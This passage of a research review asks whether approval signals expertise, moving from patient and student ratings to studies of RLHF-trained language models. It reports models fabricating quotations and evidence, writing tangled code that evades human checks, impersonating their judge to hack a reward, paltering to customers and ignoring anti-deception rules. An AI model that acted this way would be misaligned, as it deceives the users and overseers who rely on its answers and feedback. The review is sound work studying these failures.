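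Several of the original researchers studied the question again with 92,952 patients in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019). They found no link between satisfaction and death when they adjusted only for characteristics such as age and income. When they also adjusted for health, the most satisfied quarter had 57 per cent higher odds of dying within the two-year survey. Further adjustment for smoking, chronic conditions and use of care hardly changed the figure. If hidden illness explained the link, better adjustment for illness should have weakened it. The link appeared only in women, which nobody had predicted.

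This is a fair reply to the simplest version of Hays's objection, but patients themselves reported the health measures that made the link appear. Someone who tends to give high marks may rate both their doctor and their own health highly, and would then look healthier in the data than they are.

All these studies take the rating and the outcome from the same patient. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* (Sanghavi, McWilliams and colleagues, 2021) instead used two largely separate samples of patients for each of 100,743 US primary care clinicians. One sample was used to measure how often a clinician's patients received any of eight services of little benefit, such as scans for ordinary back pain, and the other to measure ratings. The study sorted the clinicians into ten groups by how much low-value care their patients received. Apart from waiting times,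 average ratings never differed between groups by more than 0.058 points out of 10. On waiting times, the clinicians whose patients received the most low-value care scored 0.45 points lower than those whose patients received the least. If needless services improve ratings, the effect is too small to matter when comparing doctors.

Other research finds that good ratings accompany good care. The review *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) links better patient experience to better clinical outcomes and safer hospitals. *Association of patient experience and the quality of hospital care* (2023), a study of 17 Saudi hospitals, found fewer readmissions and infections where patients reported better experiences. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* (2021)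 found higher mortality in counties where facilities had lower ratings, though counties differ in many other ways.

Part of the explanation may be that patients can judge some of what they rate for themselves, such as whether a doctor listened or gave a clear explanation. Hays argues that patients are the best source on these things. Satisfied patients are also more likely to follow their doctors' recommendations. Patient ratings therefore seem informative about part of medical care, and the finding on mortality is too fragile to show that they mislead people about the rest.

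### Does being rated change the work?

None of this shows what professionals would have done if nobody had rated them. Pellizzari went further than the Bocconi data when he claimed that student ratings may measure, and therefore motivate, the opposite of good teaching (reported by the radio station WUTC, 2014). Braga and colleagues worry that ratings push professors towards entertainment or easier grading. If so, universities that promote professors based on their ratings have created something like the market for demeanour that Brewer saw in the courts. That is plausible, but Braga and colleagues did not observe any professor changing how they taught.

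The evidence from medicine is more direct. Fenton and colleagues cite a study in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to provide discretionary services, such as advanced scans for acute back pain. Employers that pay doctors this way may differ in other respects, so the pay scheme may not be the cause. In earlier work, Jerant and colleagues found that patients were less satisfied when a doctor refused their requests. A doctor who noticed this might agree to more requests. Sanghavi's results suggest that this would hardly improve the doctor's average rating.

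Roberts, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, come closest to testing the effect of being rated. In 2014 Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people, began requiring practices with at least 100 clinicians to publish their patients' ratings. The researchers compared practices just above this size with smaller ones that were exempt, before and after the change. Patients' experiences did not improve in the large practices relative to the small ones, even if clinicians there were trying harder to please them.

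Practices did change which scores counted, because a separate payment scheme let them decide whether to include their patient ratings. Two years after their first published scores, 96 per cent of the practices that had started in the top fifth included their ratings, compared with 68 per cent of those that had started in the bottom fifth. Roberts and colleagues did not look at treatment, so they can't rule out that doctors ordered more scans. Any one doctor in a practice of more than 100 also has little influence on its score. It is believable that ratings change what professionals do, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that ratings can be a poor measure.

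### Selection on careers and selection on answers

Even if ratings affect human professionals, the selection is mild compared with what a developer can apply to a model. The average professor in Carrell and West's data taught about seven sections of 20 students, so roughly 140 students had a chance to rate them, and each rating covered a whole term. Sanghavi's clinicians had an average of only two to three and a half respondents each in the national survey.

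If professors' ratings follow a bell curve and a university dismisses the lowest-rated tenth, the average rating of those who remain is about 0.2 standard deviations higher than before. If the scores of a model's answers also follow a bell curve, a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of 16 answers raises the average score by nearly 1.8 standard deviations, and can do this on every question.

Language models also get more precise feedback than professors do. A reward model scores each answer separately, whereas a professor who gets a good rating in December can hardly tell which explanation in October earned it. Luck weakens selection on people too, since a professor's ratings depend partly on things outside their control, such as the weather on the day students fill in the forms. When developers combine ratings from many people, individual moods largely cancel out, though shared preferences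 remain.

Human professionals also have to satisfy other experts. Like Goldman's hired witness, professors did not learn their subject from the people who judge them, so a calculus professor who cared only about ratings would still know calculus.

The effects found in people shouldn't simply be scaled up for models, because stronger selection also produces more of whatever approval measures correctly. Students at the academy, for example, did reward professors whose classes did well in calculus. Researchers can, however, make a comparison with models that is impossible with professors, who can't be observed both with and without a career of being rated. A developer can keep a copy of a model from before its training on approval and put the same questions to both versions.

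## Arguments: the disputed experiment on models that win approval for wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on signals meant to resemble human approval, and had people judge answers from each model before and after that training. People approved of more answers afterwards, although hardly any more were correct. Other researchers often cite the study as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But a second group has since reviewed the code and thinks that faults in the set-up may have caused much of the effect.

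### The tasks, the training and the evaluators

One task was reading comprehension, with multiple-choice questions from a dataset called QuALITY. The passages, many of them short stories, averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the wrong one that had tempted most readers. The model had to choose one and argue for it. In the other task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test that came with the problem, 34 on average.

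The models were Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, which date from 2023 and 2024 and are tiny by today's standards. Each model first learned to imitate example answers. Wen and colleagues then trained it further on a reward, and they tried three:

- a task-specific reward model for reading, which had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions;
- a general reward model for reading, which had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask whatever they like and choose between two models' answers;
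- for programming, a simple rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

The programming rule came from a pilot study in which evaluators mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests of their own. The rule's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between the humans' own verdicts. The full set of tests matched human verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

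For the final evaluation, 35 freelancers judged the reading answers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The freelancers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question, while reading a whole passage at normal speed takes about 15 minutes. The programming judges had ten minutes and could run each program on their own tests. All the judges were paid more for correct verdicts, and none knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training on the reward.

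### More approval for the same accuracy

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points on reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

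Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible people don't explain the result either. Laziness also doesn't explain it, because the freelancers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The freelancers also became more confident, and marked more wrong answers as correct with 100 per cent confidence.

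As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models rewarded only for correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. On the reading task, the explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators said they were unsure. This is roughly what one would expect if rewarding correctness does not affect the cues, and it suggests that the choice of reward caused the harm.

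### How the arguments and programs changed

The reading model made up evidence both before and after training on approval, but it did so more skillfully afterwards. One question was about what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals. Before training, the model defended the wrong answer with vague remarks about subscriptions and submissions. After training, it defended the same answer with quotations full of figures about national economies, which Wen and colleagues say it fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

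The arguments also became more consistent. In one case, the earlier model began by defending answer A but drifted into defending B, and an evaluator noticed. The trained model stuck to its answer. Its reasoning errors were usually subtle confusions of cause and effect, while the earlier model's mistakes were more obvious. The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even an evaluator who looked them up could be misled.

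Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests but still failed most of the official ones. In one such case, the evaluator caught the earlier model's program, which passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, but missed the trained model's, which passed only 26.8 per cent. The earlier program was split into clear parts, and its error was easy to find. The trained model's incorrect programs tended to have fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. These programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

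Training on approval seems to have misled people in two ways. The reading model's wrong answers gained features that people take as signs of a good argument. The wrong programs lost features that had helped people catch mistakes, including clear structure. An evaluator who simply preferred readable code might have been harder to fool.

Wen and colleagues also trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to try to detect the wrong programs. A similar method had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. Wen and colleagues' classifier did little better than guessing on the model trained on approval.

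### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), had originally planned to build on the experiment. They reran the reading task with the general reward model, and again the reward score rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, nearly always A in some runs and nearly always B in others. Wen and colleagues' starting model already chose B on 88.5 per cent of questions.

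The likely reason was in the code, which cut each story off after roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model. The critics asked GPT-4o, a stronger model, whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the questions, and in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases it judged that they did not. The reward models saw none of the story, only the question, the two options and the model's argument. An appendix table in the original paper lists these inputs, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission.

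Chandna and colleagues argue that a model in this position can't learn to be right. It can only guess and hide the guess behind invented quotations, which a reward model without the story can't penalise. They consider both omissions serious bugs by the standards of real RLHF, and say the original experiment therefore comes closer to deliberately eliciting misleading behaviour than to observing it under normal conditions.

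They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in much longer texts. They also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

These results have large gaps. Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three rewards and had no people judge the answers. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they didn't have the computing resources to test every change separately. They did one run with the new model and prompts but with the text still missing. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but it no longer fell while the reward score rose. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward score rises. The missing text therefore explains why the original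 model didn't improve, but can't by itself explain why it got slightly worse. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

Their definition also ignores the false positive rate, which they don't report. Even the model that reached 72 per cent could be a better expert whose arguments have become a less reliable sign that it is right.

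The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and the model had to keep its programs under 384 tokens, which might have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect on programming. They also accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in deployed systems that learned from users' reactions. They question whether it happens with hired raters in a standard set-up.

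### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a section of *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say that flawed supervision was the point of the experiment. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real raters with limited time, who can't check a long document against every argument. Earlier experiments had also used judges who couldn't read the story. They defend the shortened stories by saying that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They still call the deception unintended because they never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so.

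The critics point out that the judges in those earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. A reader who commented on the critique objected that the reply describes the work as a "model organism", a system that researchers build to have a problem so that they can study it. The original paper, however, contrasts itself with such studies and says that the misleading behaviour arose from "standard, innocuous practices".

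The reader is right that we can't learn much from the reading results about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions about stories it can't see. But the problem of choosing between experts depends on whether a model that knows more than its judge learns to inform the judge or only to impress them, not on what is standard in the industry.

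### Who was the novice?

The reply is right that the original reward models were in much the same position as Goldman's novice on the reading task, and that giving them the story would have taken them out of it. They were judging answers without the story, which contains everything there is to know for the task.

The problem is that the original model usually hadn't seen the part of the story that settled the question, so it was closer to a charlatan than an expert. Weak supervision justifies withholding the story only from the judge.

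The critics' fix, on the other hand, gives the story to both the model and the judge. A judge who has the story can look up the answer, and so is no longer a novice. Training on such a judge's verdicts makes a model more accurate, which is good to know, but it isn't what the novice needs to find out. In the critics' remaining run, neither the model nor the judge had enough of the story.

| | Judge has the story | Judge lacks the story |
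|---|---|---|
| **Model has the story** | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (Chandna and colleagues) | Missing |
| **Model sees too little of the story** | Not tested | Accuracy went from about 52% to 50% (Wen and colleagues) or stayed near chance (Chandna and colleagues) |

The freelancers who judged the final answers fall somewhere in between, because they had the story but not the time to read it. The critics didn't repeat this part of the experiment, and the bugs don't invalidate its result. People accepted the model's wrong answers more often after it was trained, even though it mostly lacked the information needed to find the right ones. So training for approval can produce arguments that have almost no knowledge behind them but still convince people, at least hurried readers. This already weakens the inference from a good performance to expertise.

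The reading experiment may also resemble part of real training. However much a model knows, some of the questions developers train it on will be too hard for it. If the raters can't check those answers either, they will reward the most convincing guess. The experiment is an extreme case, because nearly all its questions were too hard for the model. Its relevance to a current model depends on how often that model guesses, which is presumably far less often than in the experiment.

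The programming task comes closer to the missing case. In about two thirds of cases the model saw the whole problem, and the reward depended on a much weaker check than the real one. Training with a reward for correctness improved the programs, so the model could learn to solve more problems, but it hardly did so with the weaker reward. However, the model was a poor expert, since the critics measured its accuracy before this training at about 35 per cent, and the evaluators were programmers who could run tests, not novices.

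### Experiments that come close

No published experiment seems to have used the approval of a judge without access to the story to train a model that has access and can choose its own answer, though several have come close.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the same reading questions. They mainly studied debate, but for comparison they also trained a "consultant", a model that argues for one answer with no opponent. The consultant could read the whole story, while the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the parts that the consultant quoted. Training raised the share of cases in which the judge sided with the consultant from 36 to about 50 per cent, but the judge became no more accurate. The trained consultant seemed to quote less of the story, though this result was barely significant, and 98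 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. The tactics it learned also worked less reliably on a different judge.

A rough calculation shows that a judge's approval can become weaker evidence that an answer is right even when the judge's accuracy doesn't change. The consultant argued for the right answer half the time, and the judge's accuracy across all of training was 68 per cent. If it was 68 per cent at both the start and the end, the judge at first accepted 54 per cent of right answers and 18 per cent of wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. By the end it accepted 68 and 32 per cent, a ratio of about 2.1. Its accuracy stayed the same only because its rejections had become stronger evidence that an answer was wrong.

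However, Arnesen and colleagues assigned the consultant its answer, so training couldn't make it choose the true answer more often, which is the main way approval might make an expert better.

In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested this on several tasks without training the consultant on approval. On questions about a text, the consultant chose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time. Weak judges did well when it was right and badly when it was wrong. They did even worse on wrong answers the consultant had chosen than on ones the researchers had assigned. This may be because the consultant picks a wrong answer mainly when that answer looks right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses open consultancy, as a baseline for how well weak judges can label a stronger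 model's answers. It doesn't examine the effect of training the consultant on approval either.

The closest match so far comes from mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the approval of a weaker model, Flash Lite, which acted as judge. The stronger model was free to choose its answer. Its accuracy began slightly below that of the judge, which could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself, and peaked at 72.6 per cent. After that, its accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A copy that learned from the true answers reached 77.3 per cent.

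The model learned some crude tactics. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its answers included comments that impersonated the judge. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A person would probably see through the impersonation, but perhaps not the tone. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions at a time, as raters usually see them in RLHF, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster.

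Encouragingly, when the researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers, training on the judge's approval led it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They suspect that solving a problem correctly was the easier way to win approval. That makes sense because the judge could follow much of the mathematics, even though it knew less than the model could learn. With an entirely ignorant judge, correct solutions might not have been the easier option.

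Giving a model the facts may not stop it from inventing others. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, rewarding them for moving a juror, played by another model, towards conviction. The prosecutor had a list of the evidence, but with a juror who was hard to convince, its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Here too, however, the model had to argue a fixed side, and a prosecutor with a weak case has no honest way to win.

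### What the missing experiment could show

Researchers could fill the gap by giving a model the whole story, letting it choose its answer, and training it on the approval of a judge who sees only the argument. People who hadn't read the story would then judge answers from before and after training. The researchers would need to measure how often the model was right, how often people accepted its right answers, and how often they accepted its wrong ones.

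Suppose training on approval made the model more accurate without making its wrong answers more convincing. True answers would then be easier to argue for than false ones, even to someone who can't check them, perhaps because real evidence fits together better than invented evidence. Goldman's inference from a good performance to knowledge would still hold after such training, at least for models that know their subject, and the original result would apply mainly to models that are guessing.

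If accuracy held steady or rose but people accepted more of the wrong answers, novices would do well to rely more on the model's general record. A fall in accuracy would be worse, because the model would be replacing answers it could have got right with ones people were more likely to accept. Novices would be worse off even if they ignored the arguments. Lang and colleagues' theory allows for such a fall.

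The result could easily depend on when the researchers stop training. In the mathematics experiment, comparing the model before training with the model at its peak would have shown only an improvement. A consultant that starts out right 88 per cent of the time also has much more room to get worse than to improve. The researchers would therefore need to test the model at several points during training.

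The experiment would be worth running both with and without a tool that tells the judge which quotations are genuine. The tool would let the judge check one small part of an esoteric argument. If that were enough to stop the model from misleading the judge, novices could protect themselves without checking the whole argument. But the tool would catch only invented quotations, and a model could still mislead the judge by taking genuine ones out of context.

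## Persuasion as the training goal: political conversations and shopping advice

Raters in RLHF are supposed to reward good answers, so any increase in a model's persuasiveness is a side effect. Some researchers have made persuasion the goal, and reward a model for how far it changes a listener's mind. Because they know what the training selects for, they can study which features of an argument it produces and whether those features still correlate with truth.

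*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of this kind. The researchers had 19 language models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK. One position was that the country should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

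### Picking the most persuasive reply

The researchers' most successful training method used a reward model that predicted persuasion instead of approval.

1. They took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment, along with each participant's ratings before and after.
2. They cut every conversation off after its first turn, its second turn and so on, and used each fragment as a separate training example.
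3. They trained a version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to read a fragment and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be.
4. In new conversations, the model that was talking to the participant wrote 12 possible replies to each message, or 20 in the last experiment. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

This is best-of-N, repeated at every turn. It raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points from 7.3, or about a third. Hackenburg and colleagues found that post-training (any training after a model has learned to predict text) raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. With the reward model, a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

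The same method added only about 0.6 points, on a base of 9.8, to models that their developers had already trained extensively. The researchers suspect that these models' candidate replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much. That fits the formula of Shapira and colleagues, in which selection can amplify a feature only if it differs between replies.

Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse in a study of 835 Americans. Training models to imitate persuasive arguments made them more persuasive, and further training on pairs of better and worse arguments added nothing. The participants read texts instead of having conversations, and texts by GPT-4 persuaded them no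 more than neutral texts did, so the two studies may not be measuring the same thing.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight prompts, including instructions to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, and to listen first and argue later. The most effective prompt was to present facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points for a basic prompt with only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The prompts for moral appeals and for listening first were less effective than the basic prompt.

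### More facts, and a smaller share of them accurate

To find out why, the researchers used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable claim, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation, which the researchers call information density, was the best predictor of persuasion. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. The reward model also scored denser replies higher, although it hadn't been explicitly set up to look for facts.

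Most of the claims were accurate. The checker gave 81 per cent of them a score above 50. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

| Less persuasive version | More persuasive version | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025), other prompts | The same model, told to use facts | 78% → 62% |
| GPT-4.5, other prompts, second experiment | The same model, told to use facts | 70% → 56% |
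| GPT-4.5, other prompts, third experiment | The same model, told to use facts | 82% → 72% |
| Llama models without the reward model | Llama models with it | Down 2.2 points |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | GPT-4o, March 2025 | Down 12.5 points |
| Average of all conditions | The most persuasive conditions | 84% → 70% |

Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that lies persuade better than the truth. In one condition, they told a large Llama model to invent facts whenever this would be more persuasive. It made somewhat more inaccurate claims than it did with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they also found that inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims.

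Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How do AI models persuade?* offers a possible explanation. As a model makes more claims, it may run out of reliably accurate facts and turn to weaker material. A rough calculation from the published averages fits this. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate, while the most persuasive conversations contained 22.5, about seven of them inaccurate. So roughly a third of the additional claims were inaccurate, about twice the rate in an average conversation. The listener also heard about three times as many accurate facts, so it is hard to call these conversations simply misleading.

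### Why many facts look like expertise

Density of facts is a credibility cue because a person who can give twenty specific facts about housing policy in nine minutes has probably studied it. Someone who is bluffing tends to stay vague, since any figure they give could be shown to be false. But a language model can produce an invented statistic as easily as a real one. The listener could look up each claim, which makes it exoteric in principle, but few people would check twenty claims in the middle of a conversation.

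A follow-up study gives a better idea of how little listeners can tell about a speaker's expertise. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Levy worried that debaters would seem more convincing than genuine experts. In this study, ordinary commercial models with no special training in persuasion, only a prompt to use facts, were 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters.

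The models wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. Listeners were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

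This doesn't prove that listeners treat density as a sign of expertise. In the follow-up, Hackenburg and colleagues give two other explanations that fit their data equally well. Each claim might persuade a little by itself, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular listener. Density works as a cue only if people take the number of arguments itself as a sign of a strong case. Under all three explanations, training would reward a model for making more claims, and the claims wouldn't need to be true.

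These experiments also cannot give a likelihood ratio for the positions themselves. The researchers assigned the positions, many of which have no agreed right answer, so a dense argument was no evidence that the model's side was better. The experiments can only show whether an individual claim is more likely to be true when it comes from a dense conversation, and on the averages above it is slightly less likely.

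A patient listener could still make use of those facts by checking a few at random. If 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, checking three would turn up at least one inaccurate one about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent if 16 per cent were inaccurate. Future models will probably make more claims that listeners can check. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a newer model, given the same persuasion prompt, made about 2.9 times as many checkable claims per message as the models in the *Science* study.

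### A shopping assistant trained to satisfy customers

In politics, people may be persuaded of something that is neither true nor false. Shopping is simpler, because whether a phone supports 5G is a matter of fact. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied small Llama models that had learned to advise customers in a simulated shop. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech made without regard for truth.

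Each product had eight features. The assistant could see all or some of them, while the customer could see only the price. The training, which much the same team had described in *RLHS* (2025), rewarded the assistant for the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, before the customer found out what they had bought. In *RLHS*, the rater can be either a person or a language model standing in for one, and *Machine Bullshit* calls the raters only "evaluators", so its satisfaction scores shouldn't be read as the opinions of real shoppers.

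After training, more than 80 per cent of answers received the top rating of 5, which the paper gives as an increase of 48 per cent. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, looked for four kinds of misleading language in the answers, and found increases in all of them:

- empty rhetoric, meaning fluent language with no substance, rose by 39.8 per cent;
- weasel words, such as "studies suggest" or "may help", rose by 26.8 per cent;
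- paltering, or using selective truths to create a false impression, rose by 57.8 per cent;
- unverified claims rose by 55.6 per cent.

These labels are somewhat subjective. The people Liang and colleagues asked to apply them agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, although o3-mini matched the majority view 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

A separate test depends less on judgements about style. The researchers picked the cheapest product in each scenario and varied what the assistant could see about the feature the customer wanted. One of the Llama models gave these results:

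| What the assistant could see | Said the product had the feature, before training | The same, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

This is close to a direct measurement of cue collapse. Before training, the assistant was 7.4 times as likely to say that a product had the feature when it did as when it didn't. After training, it was 1.4 times as likely. A warning that the product lacked the feature remained very informative, because the assistant almost never gave one wrongly. But it gave that warning for only 26 per cent of the products without the feature, down from 62 per cent.

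The assistant still seemed to have access to the facts. Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probability it gave to each answer as a measure of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the size of the correlation between these beliefs and what the assistant told customers. An honest adviser scores near 0, and so does a consistent liar, because the liar's statements still depend on the truth. Training raised the index by 0.285, and it changed the assistant's beliefs much less than it changed whether the assistant reported them.

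This is close to the experiment that was missing for the reading task, since the assistant often has facts the customer lacks and is free to tell the truth. Training on approval still made it less truthful. Shopping may be an especially bad case, though. Customers hope to hear that the cheapest product has what they want, so an honest answer often disappoints them, whereas a judge reading an argument about a short story usually doesn't mind which answer is right.

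Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value that customers got from their purchases. Before training, paltering (misleading people with true statements) and unverified claims did similar damage. After training, paltering did nearly twice as much damage as before and was clearly the most harmful kind, while empty rhetoric had no measurable effect. An adviser palters, for example, by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Because each statement is true, paltering would not lower the accuracy scores used in the political experiments, and a listener who checked three claims at random would not catch it.

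*RLHS* proposes collecting the customer's feedback later, after simulating what happens when they use the product. By then the claim about 5G is exoteric, like the eclipse prediction in Goldman's example, because the customer can check it. Their approval therefore depends on whether the claim was true.

### Prosecutors rewarded for changing a juror's mind

The October 2026 Old Bailey study by Wei and colleagues looks more closely at how a model behaves when only belief change counts. The prosecutors were Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. After each of three speeches, the juror stated its probability of convicting. The prosecutor's reward was the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

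With a stubborn juror, who began at 10 per cent, the smaller prosecutor raised the probability by 49 points before training and 86 points after it. Wei and colleagues also used the model that played the juror to audit each trial for 42 persuasive strategies, 11 of which the researchers considered illegitimate. The average number of illegitimate strategies per trial rose by more than a quarter. The largest increases were in inventing evidence, misrepresenting real evidence and pressing the juror with lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". By the end of training, nearly every trial with a stubborn juror included some invention, compared with 73 per cent of trials with a neutral one. The models also invented more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

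In this experiment, unlike the political ones, false statements went with greater persuasion. Inventing and misrepresenting evidence were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final probability, after adjusting for the case, the model and the prompt. So were some legitimate strategies, including appeals to logic. The juror was a language model, which may be easier to fool than a person, or may at least be fooled in different ways. The prosecutors also had only a short list of evidence, while the political models could draw on everything they had learned. If AISI is right that models run out of good facts, a prosecutor would run out much sooner.

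Wei and colleagues then tried to separate deception from hallucination, in which a model fails to recognise that a claim has no support. They collected claims that the prosecutors had invented at different stages of training and asked the models whether each one was true. In one version, the models saw the background and evidence but no conversation. In the other, the researchers replayed the trial up to just before the invented claim, and a judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer. If a model rejects the claim, it could recognise that the claim was invented, which points to deception, while hallucination is the more likely explanation if it accepts the claim.

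They found both. Inventions from later in training were easier to recognise as false, so the prosecutors had made bolder claims. But the later models were also worse at recognising the same inventions, and all the models made more mistakes when put back in the role of prosecutor. The shopping assistant's beliefs, by contrast, changed fairly little during its training. An obvious weakness of the test is that a model that can reject a claim when asked may not have represented it as false while writing the speech.

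Several remedies failed. Telling the prosecutors which strategies were forbidden, or first training them on examples of honest advocacy, helped initially, but the effect faded as they continued to be rewarded only for changing beliefs. Some wrote in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and then used it. Extra training in spotting fabrications made them almost perfect at it but hardly changed how often they used illegitimate strategies.

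Wei and colleagues succeeded by changing the reward, subtracting 0.3 for each illegitimate strategy that the auditor found. Combined with the list of forbidden strategies and honest examples written by a stronger model, this reduced illegitimate strategies from their pre-training levels by 72 per cent in the smaller prosecutor and 60 per cent in the larger one. Pressure on the juror was easier to eliminate than distortion of the facts. The prosecutors' persuasive effect also rose, by 31 per cent in the smaller and 48 per cent in the larger, though they gained much less persuasive power than those trained without the penalty.

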